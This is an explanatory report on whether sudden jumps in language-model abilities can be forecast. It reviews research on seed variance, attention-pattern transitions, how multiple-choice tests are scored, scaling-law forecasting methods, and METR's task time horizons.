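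As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20 percent rose gradually for the most part, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common result, however, jumped from low to high. A simple formula explains how both can happen:

$$\text{average score} = \pi(N)\,s_1 + \bigl(1 - \pi(N)\bigr)\,s_0$$

Here $\pi(N)$ is the share of runs of size $N$ that succeed, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the typical scores of successful and failed runs. If $\pi$ rises smoothly, the average score does too, even though hardly any runs score near that average.

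The table below uses invented numbers. Each run scores either 5 or 95 percent, and two laboratories each train one model per size.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average over many runs | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 86% | 95% | 95% |

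Both laboratories would report a threshold but disagree about where it is. With these numbers, 57 percent of laboratories would see a single clean jump, and most of the rest would see scores go up and down. Zhao's team found real examples of such disagreement in a second task, counting. With the same data and settings, one seed gave a nearly straight line across model sizes and another gave a sudden jump.

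The addition experiment also had a true threshold. Models with a single layer never managed to add the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer (an attention head is a component that links each token to earlier ones). But most runs failed until the models were larger, and a study with one run per size would probably have put the threshold at one of those larger sizes. This matters for forecasts because a model well below the apparent threshold might already have the ability if its developer had a lucky training run.

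In the counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of model sizes before rising again, while the successful runs kept getting better. Some of Jason Wei's examples of models that get worse before they improve could have the same cause, though nobody has rerun those models with enough seeds to find out.

### From toy problems to language models

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao's team started with two open models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then retrained 80 copies for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

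With 5 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero on the test. With 10 percent, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 scored around chance or better. The larger model needed fewer questions, and all of its copies scored at chance or better with 10 percent. The loss on MMLU answers was also clustered, and a statistical test put the probability of a single cluster producing this pattern below one in a thousand. The ordinary training loss formed one smooth hump across the same 80 seeds, so the differences between copies were not visible in it.

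A score of 25 percent on MMLU is chance level, and a model that scored near zero wasn't answering with one of the four letters at all. The clusters therefore mostly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that hadn't, and provide little evidence of what the models knew about history or law. Learning the format is a less likely explanation for Du's threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start in Du's experiments.

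In a third experiment, on grammar, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct rule and a shortcut based on word order. They were then tested to see which rule they had learned. Models with three layers scored around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the shortcut perfectly. Averaging over random seeds didn't always smooth the curve. The average score jumped from near zero to about 80 percent when the share of training sentences that favored the correct rule reached 10 percent.

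### What changes inside the model

None of this explains why a run should suddenly succeed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the network in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. For each token, an attention head takes information from earlier tokens, using a weight to set how much it takes from each one. Together, these weights form the head's attention pattern. A useful pattern might link each token to the one just before it.

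The researchers studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number. By the end of training, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million could do this. Some of the smaller models never learned to. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

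The researchers tracked a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct number. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, these copies are 1,000 steps apart, so the rise took less than 1 percent of training. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one in which the model had to work out who receives something in a sentence.

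The jumps coincided with new attention patterns. To test whether the patterns caused the jumps, Baherwani's team took the first saved version of the model that could do a task and the version saved just before it. They gave both the same text and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads in the earlier version with those from the later one. This change alone recovered most of the missing performance. One head was not enough. In the number task, for instance, the model needed one head that looked back at the previous token and another that copied.

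This is better evidence than a curve, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect. But the copying made the ability appear only one saved copy earlier, and a model that close to learning a task may need little help. The researchers also chose the 16 heads that made the most difference. Each task used a single prompt, and the timing varies slightly between prompts, so an average over many prompts would rise a little less sharply.

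Another of their experiments suggests how even a continuous metric can fail to show progress. A small model read 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and had to produce 16 more. Each output depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. A model that has identified only two of the three bits does no better than a coin flip, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. The loss therefore stays flat until some attention head attends to all three. In the experiment, the loss sat on long plateaus and fell in steps as the model learned one output after another. When the researchers pushed the attention weights toward the right bits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

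Partial knowledge probably helps more with most real skills than it does with this puzzle. Still, the puzzle is a concrete reason to doubt that every hidden ability leaves a trace that a better metric could detect.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

The quantization model of neural scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed, offers an explanation for how a model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if it learns skills abruptly. They hypothesize that a model learns many separate skills, called quanta, each of them abruptly. Each new skill lowers the loss slightly, and these many small drops add up to a curve that looks smooth. Baherwani and colleagues see their own results as support for this hypothesis.

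A little arithmetic shows that this can work. Suppose that the $k$-th most useful skill accounts for a part of the loss proportional to $1/k^2$, and that models learn the most useful skills first. After $n$ skills, the loss that remains is

$$L_n \propto \sum_{k > n} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

This is a power law, like the scaling laws researchers measure. Learning the hundredth skill removes about 1 percent of the remaining loss, too little to notice on a graph, but the score on a test of that skill alone would jump from zero to full marks.

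Under the quantization model, abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, but the model doesn't make those abilities much easier to predict. A forecaster would need to know how useful each skill is for predicting the training text, which seems hard to work out in advance for a skill such as finding flaws in software.

Training data can also move a threshold. Berti and colleagues summarize a study in which Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. If the share of biographies was too low, a model learned almost none of the facts in them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. The same happened above a critical model size, and both transitions appeared in the loss on text held back from training, which is a continuous measure. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity,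 which training uses where it lowers the loss most, so rare material may get none. A developer could therefore bring out an ability by changing the mix of training data, without the increase in scale that an outsider might notice.

Even a tiny model can change in a way that its loss curve doesn't show. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. At a distinct point in training, its output turned from fragments into proper words. They detected this transition in statistics on the vocabulary.

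### Thousands of models without a jump

A much larger body of data seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) examines how scale, type of training and model design affect test results. In a 2025 paper that Berti and colleagues describe, Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. One set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and the other covered 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks.

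None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic flat line followed by a sharp rise. Scores changed continuously with model size, though often in waves or U-shapes. Gains leveled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond that, results became unpredictable, and on three of the harder tests they declined. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

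Du's team found a clear turning point on MMLU and GSM8K, but Sun and Wang's leaderboard study found none on the same two tests. The main reason is probably the horizontal axis. Sun and Wang sorted models by size rather than loss, and open models of the same size have trained on very different amounts and kinds of text. Some will be past a given loss threshold and others won't, so the average rises gradually even if every model has a sharp turning point, just as it does when averaging over seeds. Sun and Wang also fitted smooth curves to the data, which tends to hide sharp turns.

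The leaderboard study and the experiments therefore don't refute each other. The leaderboard study shows that gradual improvement is the expected pattern for a typical open model when only its size is known. But a defense forecaster usually cares more about the best model than about a typical one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model on the leaderboard is open and that the leaderboard had stopped taking submissions by 13 March 2025. The data therefore can't show how the leading closed models developed or how later models perform.

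### From small models to the frontier

Du's model with 32 billion parameters had the largest training run in these experiments, at about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, one and a half times as much as GPT-3. Most of the other runs were tiny. For example, each of Zhao's addition models trained within six hours on a single chip. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

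Luck may matter less for large models. In the Pythia experiments, the largest models learned the number task with every seed, and the share of successful runs also rose with size in Zhao's addition task. If this holds at the frontier, a skill well within a model's reach should appear in every run. Skills at the edge of its reach could still depend on the seed, and outsiders would find this hard to check because developers can't afford to repeat their largest runs. One laboratory's failure would then be weak evidence that a rival will fail at the same scale.

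Broad skills raise a different problem because they combine many narrow ones. Jumps on unrelated questions should mostly average out, but a model can't do a task that requires all of its component skills at once until it has learned the last of them. Breaking into a network or running an experiment is closer to this kind of task.

Even adding up scores on many questions doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. MMLU covers a range of subjects, yet Du's models started to improve on it only when their loss fell to a certain level, which was about the same for three other benchmarks in two languages. Du and colleagues' only explanation is that these four tests are harder than the other eight, and they caution that larger models won't necessarily reach new thresholds.

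## Can test scores be predicted from the smooth curve beneath them?

Test scores can sometimes be predicted from a smooth underlying curve, but the forecaster also needs a reliable way to convert whatever improves smoothly into a score. On many tests that link is weak. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that it is weak on multiple-choice tests because the score also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options. Rylan Schaeffer had argued a year earlier that most reported jumps are explained by how the tests are scored, but the newer paper shows that removing a jump doesn't make a score predictable.

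### From a probability to a mark

Test software marks a multiple-choice answer in several steps. It starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option, out of everything the model could have written. It then undoes the logarithm, divides by the total probability of the options on offer, and gives a mark if the right option has the largest share:

$$\ln p_{\text{right}} \;\to\; p_{\text{right}} \;\to\; s_{\text{right}} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{\sum_i p_i} \;\to\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\text{right}} \text{ is the largest share} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

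Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, and $s_{\text{right}}$ is the right option's share.

Schaeffer's team followed these steps for five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For every question, they measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute within a family. A correlation of 1 means the result rose with every increase in compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Undoing the logarithm made no difference, because it leaves the models in the same order. Including the wrong options in the calculation reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40 percent. Turning the shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

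The wrong options matter because their probabilities tend to rise with scale too. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 4 percent and the three wrong ones 6 percent in total, with the rest going to text that isn't on the list. A larger model gives them 8 and 18 percent. The right option's probability has doubled, but its share of the total for the four options has fallen from 40 to 31 percent.

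Even the share doesn't settle the mark. In this example, two models both give the right option 0.40:

| | Right option | Wrong options | Brier score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.575 | 0 |

On a question with four options, a model is sure to get the mark if it gives the correct option more than half of the probability, and sure to miss it if it gives less than a quarter. In between, the mark depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. The Brier score, where lower is better, changes less abruptly than the mark, but calculating it still requires the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that using it did nothing to restore the lost correlation, so a smooth metric can still be hard to forecast.

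Averaging over many questions reduces random scatter, so a benchmark total is steadier than the score on a single question, but this helps only partly. Both models in the table give wrong options an average probability of 0.20, and that average doesn't show that Model B's most probable option is a wrong one. The researchers suggest forecasting each wrong option on each question separately, but they aren't sure this is possible, because wrong options on questions with the same $p_{\text{right}}$ can differ in probability by several orders of magnitude.

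The final drop, from shares to marks, is partly an effect of the arithmetic. Even if every model below some size gets a question wrong and every larger one gets it right, the rank correlation between marks and compute can't exceed about 0.87, because marks are only zeros and ones. If the change comes nine tenths of the way up the range of models, the correlation is about 0.52. This effect doesn't explain the fall from 90 to 40 percent, which happens before any marking.

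### Forecasts by people who trained the models

A correlation among finished models is not a forecast. The best-known real forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, the company predicted its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It counted how often each model's attempts at a problem passed, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of this pass rate:

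$$-\,\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $\alpha$ and $k$ are fitted constants. This is much the same formula that roughly fits GPT-3's addition scores, but OpenAI applied it before anyone knew the answer.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. According to the company, the other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method also requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once, given enough tries, so OpenAI was forecasting the growth of a skill that its small models already had to a slight degree. The report also describes a test where extrapolation failed, Hindsight Neglect, which measures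 whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* gives a fuller public record of PassUntil, the method of letting a model try each question until it succeeds. The researchers used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of two 2.4-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Their best prediction on HumanEval was 5.987 percent, against a true score of 5.990, which is the 0.05 percent error reported in the paper's abstract. The errors on three other results were 1.7, 2.9 and 19 percent. These errors are respectable for such low scores, but the predictions covered only a small increase in scale. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter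 models took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The same team tried eight tasks in which a model must follow deliberately odd patterns in its prompt. On five, performance accelerated with model size relative to the curve that had worked on the other tests. The other three were so hard that the smallest models gave too little data. A curve that assumes two competing mechanisms inside the model fitted the acceleration better, but the researchers fitted it afterward and don't claim they could have predicted the acceleration.

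According to a proof in the paper, tasks with many steps shouldn't accelerate in this way. If the success rate on each step follows the power law, easy steps soon become reliable and the hardest step then limits progress, so improvement on the whole task slows down by the paper's measure. This is mildly reassuring for a forecaster, but it depends on every step improving along its own smooth curve.

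PassUntil and OpenAI's method both need a few successes to count. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case, in which all the available models are still at or near chance. They started with saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model, in its version with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy, meaning that they trained it further on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at an earlier point in pretraining, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The team fitted the relationship:

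$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $E$ is the loss at which scores start to rise after fine-tuning on $D$ examples, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. Reducing $D$ to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

Snell's team checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had already improved on the tests. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at which scores would start to improve was within 0.1 of the true value. The team then removed the most advanced copies of the small model to see how early a prediction would still work. It worked with 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, this gives 5 to 11 months of warning. The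 method predicts when scores will rise above chance but not how high they will go.

A small error in predicted loss can also mean a large error in predicted model size. All three of Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored below 0.2 percent on APPS, a hard programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise once loss fell by another 0.15. On LLaMA 2's scaling curve, that drop meant growing from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the prediction.

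### Forecasts from public test results

Outsiders rarely get saved copies from a training run, but they can often see a model's test results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families. They reduced these to three composite scores, which captured about 97 percent of the variation between models. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80 percent by itself. An S-shaped curve then links the composites to a more difficult task:

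$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)}}$$

where the $S$ terms are the composite scores and the other constants come from the fit.

Ruan's team usually fitted the curve on 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. Their main examples were four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. The composites predicted the stronger models' scores well, even when the models used for fitting performed poorly. Training compute predicted them much less well, because model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The team published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves also predicted the newer models' scores on these four tasks well. This is stronger evidence than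 a fit to old data, because the team could not have adjusted the curves to suit the new models.

But the method uses a model's own scores on standard tests, so it predicts how an existing model will do on another test. To predict how a future model will do, a forecaster must first predict its composite scores. Within a model family, these scores rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but that trend helps only a forecaster who knows the future model's compute and expects it to be trained with the same recipe.

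Ruan's team also predicted results on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task. The predictions relied heavily on programming scores. They were accurate for the strongest models, but the test covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

### How often the link fails

Successful forecasts may cover tasks that are unusually easy to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved in a smooth, predictable way as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped late. The 39 percent is the share of tasks with a curve that is easy to extend, not the share of forecasts that succeed, and a more flexible method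 might handle some of the rest.

Choices that seem minor also changed the results. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, one study found a clean upward trend and another found scores that rose and fell. Some failures to find a trend had more to do with the study than with the models. For instance, BoolQ seemed to show no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques could make such forecasts routine.

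Some later results are more encouraging. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper, cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute when the training conditions were controlled. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a more common two-stage approach that predicts loss from compute, then the score from the loss. One version fits the second stage only after scores have begun to rise, so it can't predict when the rise will begin.

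*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it wasn't trained on. However, a low average error could still hide a large error on the few tasks where accuracy jumps.

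Even the smooth curve takes work to find. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. Small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the model. The scaling law was invisible when the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, appeared with 64, and became accurate only with 256. They warn that small errors still compound when a forecaster extends the curve, and that later stages of training add other difficulties.

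The tasks in this research are also easier than those a defense forecaster cares about. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that nobody had tested earlier methods of this kind on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

### Better scores without a larger pretraining run

Most of these methods concern pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. That focus was reasonable for exam scores in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage that mostly made it more helpful and better behaved. Developers have since put much more effort into later training and into methods used while the model is answering. A forecast based on pretraining compute misses the gains from this work.

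Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to a good result. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding, this can teach the skill directly. The GPT-4 report includes an early example in a table of GSM8K results. Minerva, which Google built by training PaLM further on mathematics, scored 58.8 percent, while DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 87.3 percent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a second model ranking its answers. Chinchilla's pretraining used less than a quarter as much compute as PaLM's, so a forecast from pretraining compute would have put the two in the wrong order. The figures don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from ranking the answers.

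Computation at answer time is another way to raise a score. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, and something can recognize a correct solution, the chance of success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. This improvement comes from running the same model more times. Models can also use extra computation to write out a longer chain of reasoning before they answer.

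The harness, the software around a model in a test, determines how well the model can use those tries. It may let the model run code, read error messages or keep notes. On HumanEval, OpenAI lists scores of 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5, 65.8 percent for GPT-3.5 with CodeT and 67.0 percent for GPT-4. CodeT generates many candidate programs and tests for them, then picks a program that does well. The two GPT-3.5 scores may come from different versions, but the comparison suggests that better use of an older model could provide most of the gain from a new generation. A new harness can also improve a model months after its release, with no training run for an analyst to detect.

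These gains needn't be unpredictable. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much stronger ones would gain on GSM8K from step-by-step prompting, and from taking the most common of five answers. They list fine-tuning and heavier answer-time computation as questions for later work. Forecasting is difficult because pretraining compute no longer captures enough of what a developer does to improve a model. An outsider who used scaling laws to forecast GPT-4 in February 2023 similarly concluded that the forecast's biggest limitation was probably its neglect of algorithmic advances (*Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*).

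### What an outsider cannot observe

Most of these methods suit the company that trains the model. For an analyst studying a rival state's models, much depends on whether the developer lets people download them:

| Method | What it needs | Rival's downloadable model | Rival's closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power law | Smaller models with the same recipe, and their compute | Partly, if several sizes are public | No |
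| PassUntil | Smaller models with the same recipe, and many tries | Partly, if several sizes are public | No |
| Snell and colleagues | Saved copies from training that can be fine-tuned | Rarely | No |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Past accuracy and token losses | Rarely | No |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on standard tests | Yes | Yes, if the analyst can use it or trust its published scores |

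An analyst who downloads a model can read the probability it gives each answer option and fine-tune it to look for hidden skills. But developers often publish only the finished version. The analyst can estimate pretraining compute at six FLOP per parameter per token only if the developer discloses how much text it used, and this estimate leaves out later training.

A closed model may return only text, without the probabilities it assigned to that text. The analyst can still estimate a success rate by asking the same question thousands of times, but this is expensive and shows the developer which skills the analyst is studying. Even companies in friendly countries withhold information, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. A state that trains a model for its own armed forces has stronger reasons for secrecy and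 might not reveal that the model exists.

Training similar models at home is a poor substitute because the analyst is unlikely to have the same pretraining data. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that the link between loss and ability can hold even across different model designs, but only when the models share pretraining data.

Forecasts based on test scores can be too high or too low. Ruan and colleagues assume that test questions haven't leaked into the training data. If they have, a model's scores on standard tests will be too high, and the method will overrate it on harder tasks. If a rival releases only a weaker version of its model, or the analyst tests it with a poor harness, the forecast will be too low.

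## How do long tasks and time horizons change the forecast?

Long tasks strengthen the case for all-or-nothing scores. A 32-step supply plan is of little use to a military staff if 31 steps are right but the last sends the fuel to the wrong port. The staff cares how often the model finishes the whole job. If models go from almost never finishing it to finishing it most of the time within one generation, the change is real for the user, even if it is a metric artifact and nothing abrupt happened inside the model. Boaz Barak similarly argues on Windows on Theory that not all emergent abilities are a mirage, because reasoning often means solving a series of smaller tasks, and one wrong answer can lead to errors in the rest.

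Forecasters may still be able to predict a jump that matters to users. If they can measure the success rate per step, they can work out the score on the whole task before any model has finished it. When nobody can list the steps, forecasters can use time horizons, which rate a task by how long it takes a person.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

If a task has 32 equally hard steps, errors are independent and a single error ruins the result, a model with a per-step success rate of $p$ finishes the task with probability $p^{32}$. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to answers several tokens long.

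| Per-step success rate | All 32 steps right | Steps the model completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 14 |
| 0.98 | 52.4% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 96.8% | 693 |

A model whose per-step success rate improves from 0.90 to 0.98 goes from almost always failing the full task to succeeding slightly more than half the time. Anyone tracking the per-step rate would have expected this, but only if they had measured the rate precisely. An evaluator who tests 100 steps and sees 95 successes can't rule out a true rate of 0.93 or 0.97, which would mean succeeding on the full task 10 or 38 percent of the time. Testing several thousand steps would distinguish the two.

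Even the 3.4 percent success rate in the top row can be dangerous, because a model with that rate has an almost 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Such a model could be useful to an attacker who needs to get into a network only once and loses little by failing, but not to a commander who has to rely on the first attempt.

These calculations assume that steps and tries fail independently, but tries often fail for a shared reason. If a model doesn't know about the one flaw that would let it into a system, its tenth try will fail like its first. In the extreme case, the model always solves 3.4 percent of tasks and never solves the others, so ten tries succeed no more often than one. Within a run, shared causes of failure make the formula's estimate too low, as clustered token errors do. If a model's per-step success rate is 0.90 only because it misreads its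 instructions in one run out of ten, it finishes 90 percent of its tasks.

Error recovery changes the result just as much. Suppose the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, detects 90 percent of its errors and retries those steps once. The effective success rate per step rises to 0.981, and success on the whole task rises from 3.4 to 54 percent. A developer could therefore produce a jump in task success by training a model to check its work, without improving its first attempts.

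A single hard step can also make the average misleading. If 31 steps have a success rate of 0.99 and one has a rate of 0.05, the average is 0.96, which would suggest a 28 percent success rate on the whole task, but the actual rate is 3.7 percent. Perfecting the 31 easy steps would raise it only to 5 percent, while raising the hard step to 0.5 would raise it to 37 percent. A forecaster has to find the hard step and track progress on it, but as Barak has pointed out, people often can't break a task down correctly until a model has solved it.

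### Do models tire?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to find the longest task that a model can finish with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

This calculation assumes that $p$, the chance of getting each step right, stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.995 then adds only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that the model finishes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. Each further doubling requires roughly halving the error rate again, so on a short test, steady exponential growth in task length looks like progress stopping. A flat curve near the top of a short test could tempt people to think that progress is over, much as the flat curves of 2022 tempted them to conclude that an ability was out of reach.

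The team then checked whether $p$ stays constant. To test execution alone, they gave the models all the knowledge and planning the task required. Each model received a list that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant $p$ would have to be about 0.955 or lower to produce that result, so a forecast from the first step would have been much too optimistic.

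The success rate fell as the runs got longer. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, probably because of the length of the text. Accuracy fell further when they planted errors in the record, and it fell more as they planted more. Earlier mistakes in the record therefore make new ones more likely, and this was also true of larger models.

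Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not. They also completed many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps without written reasoning, while its thinking version, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Under the formula, those last two models make about 1.6 and 0.33 errors per thousand steps, so GPT-5's fivefold lead comes from making roughly one error fewer in every thousand. Adding up numbers is far simpler than real work, but the results give forecasters reason for caution, because per-step error rates from short tests don't carry over to long runs, and a change in training method can remove a weakness that greater size did not.

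### Difficulty measured in human time

Few real tasks consist of equal steps. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new results, describes the method. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR records whether each attempt succeeds.

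METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. In terms of the length itself, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

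A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. When agents complete a task, they usually take a fraction of the human time. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. In a long task, later work depends on earlier work, as in debugging a system where every repair exposes a new fault.

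METR scores each attempt as pass or fail, without partial credit, but the time horizon can still move gradually because the tasks range from a few seconds to more than 16 hours. For most models, some tasks are at the edge of what the model can do. If every task took eight hours, weak models would all score near zero.

### What the curve smooths over

The curve can fit badly where there are few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that METR's first results, published in March 2025, included only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, succeeded on almost 60 percent of those that took one to two hours and on none that took two to four. METR's curve passed between these results and gave a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on most of the one-to-two-hour tasks. A fit that drops the logistic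 assumption gives wider margins of error but a similar trend over the years, so the problem matters more for judging one model than for judging the rate of progress.

A 50 percent success rate can also mean either that a model has an even chance on every task of a given length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, fell in between. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it solved about a third every time and a third never, and its results varied on the remaining third. If a model had an even chance on every task, ten tries at each would almost guarantee a success. With ten tries at each task, GPT-5 would probably have solved about two thirds of them.

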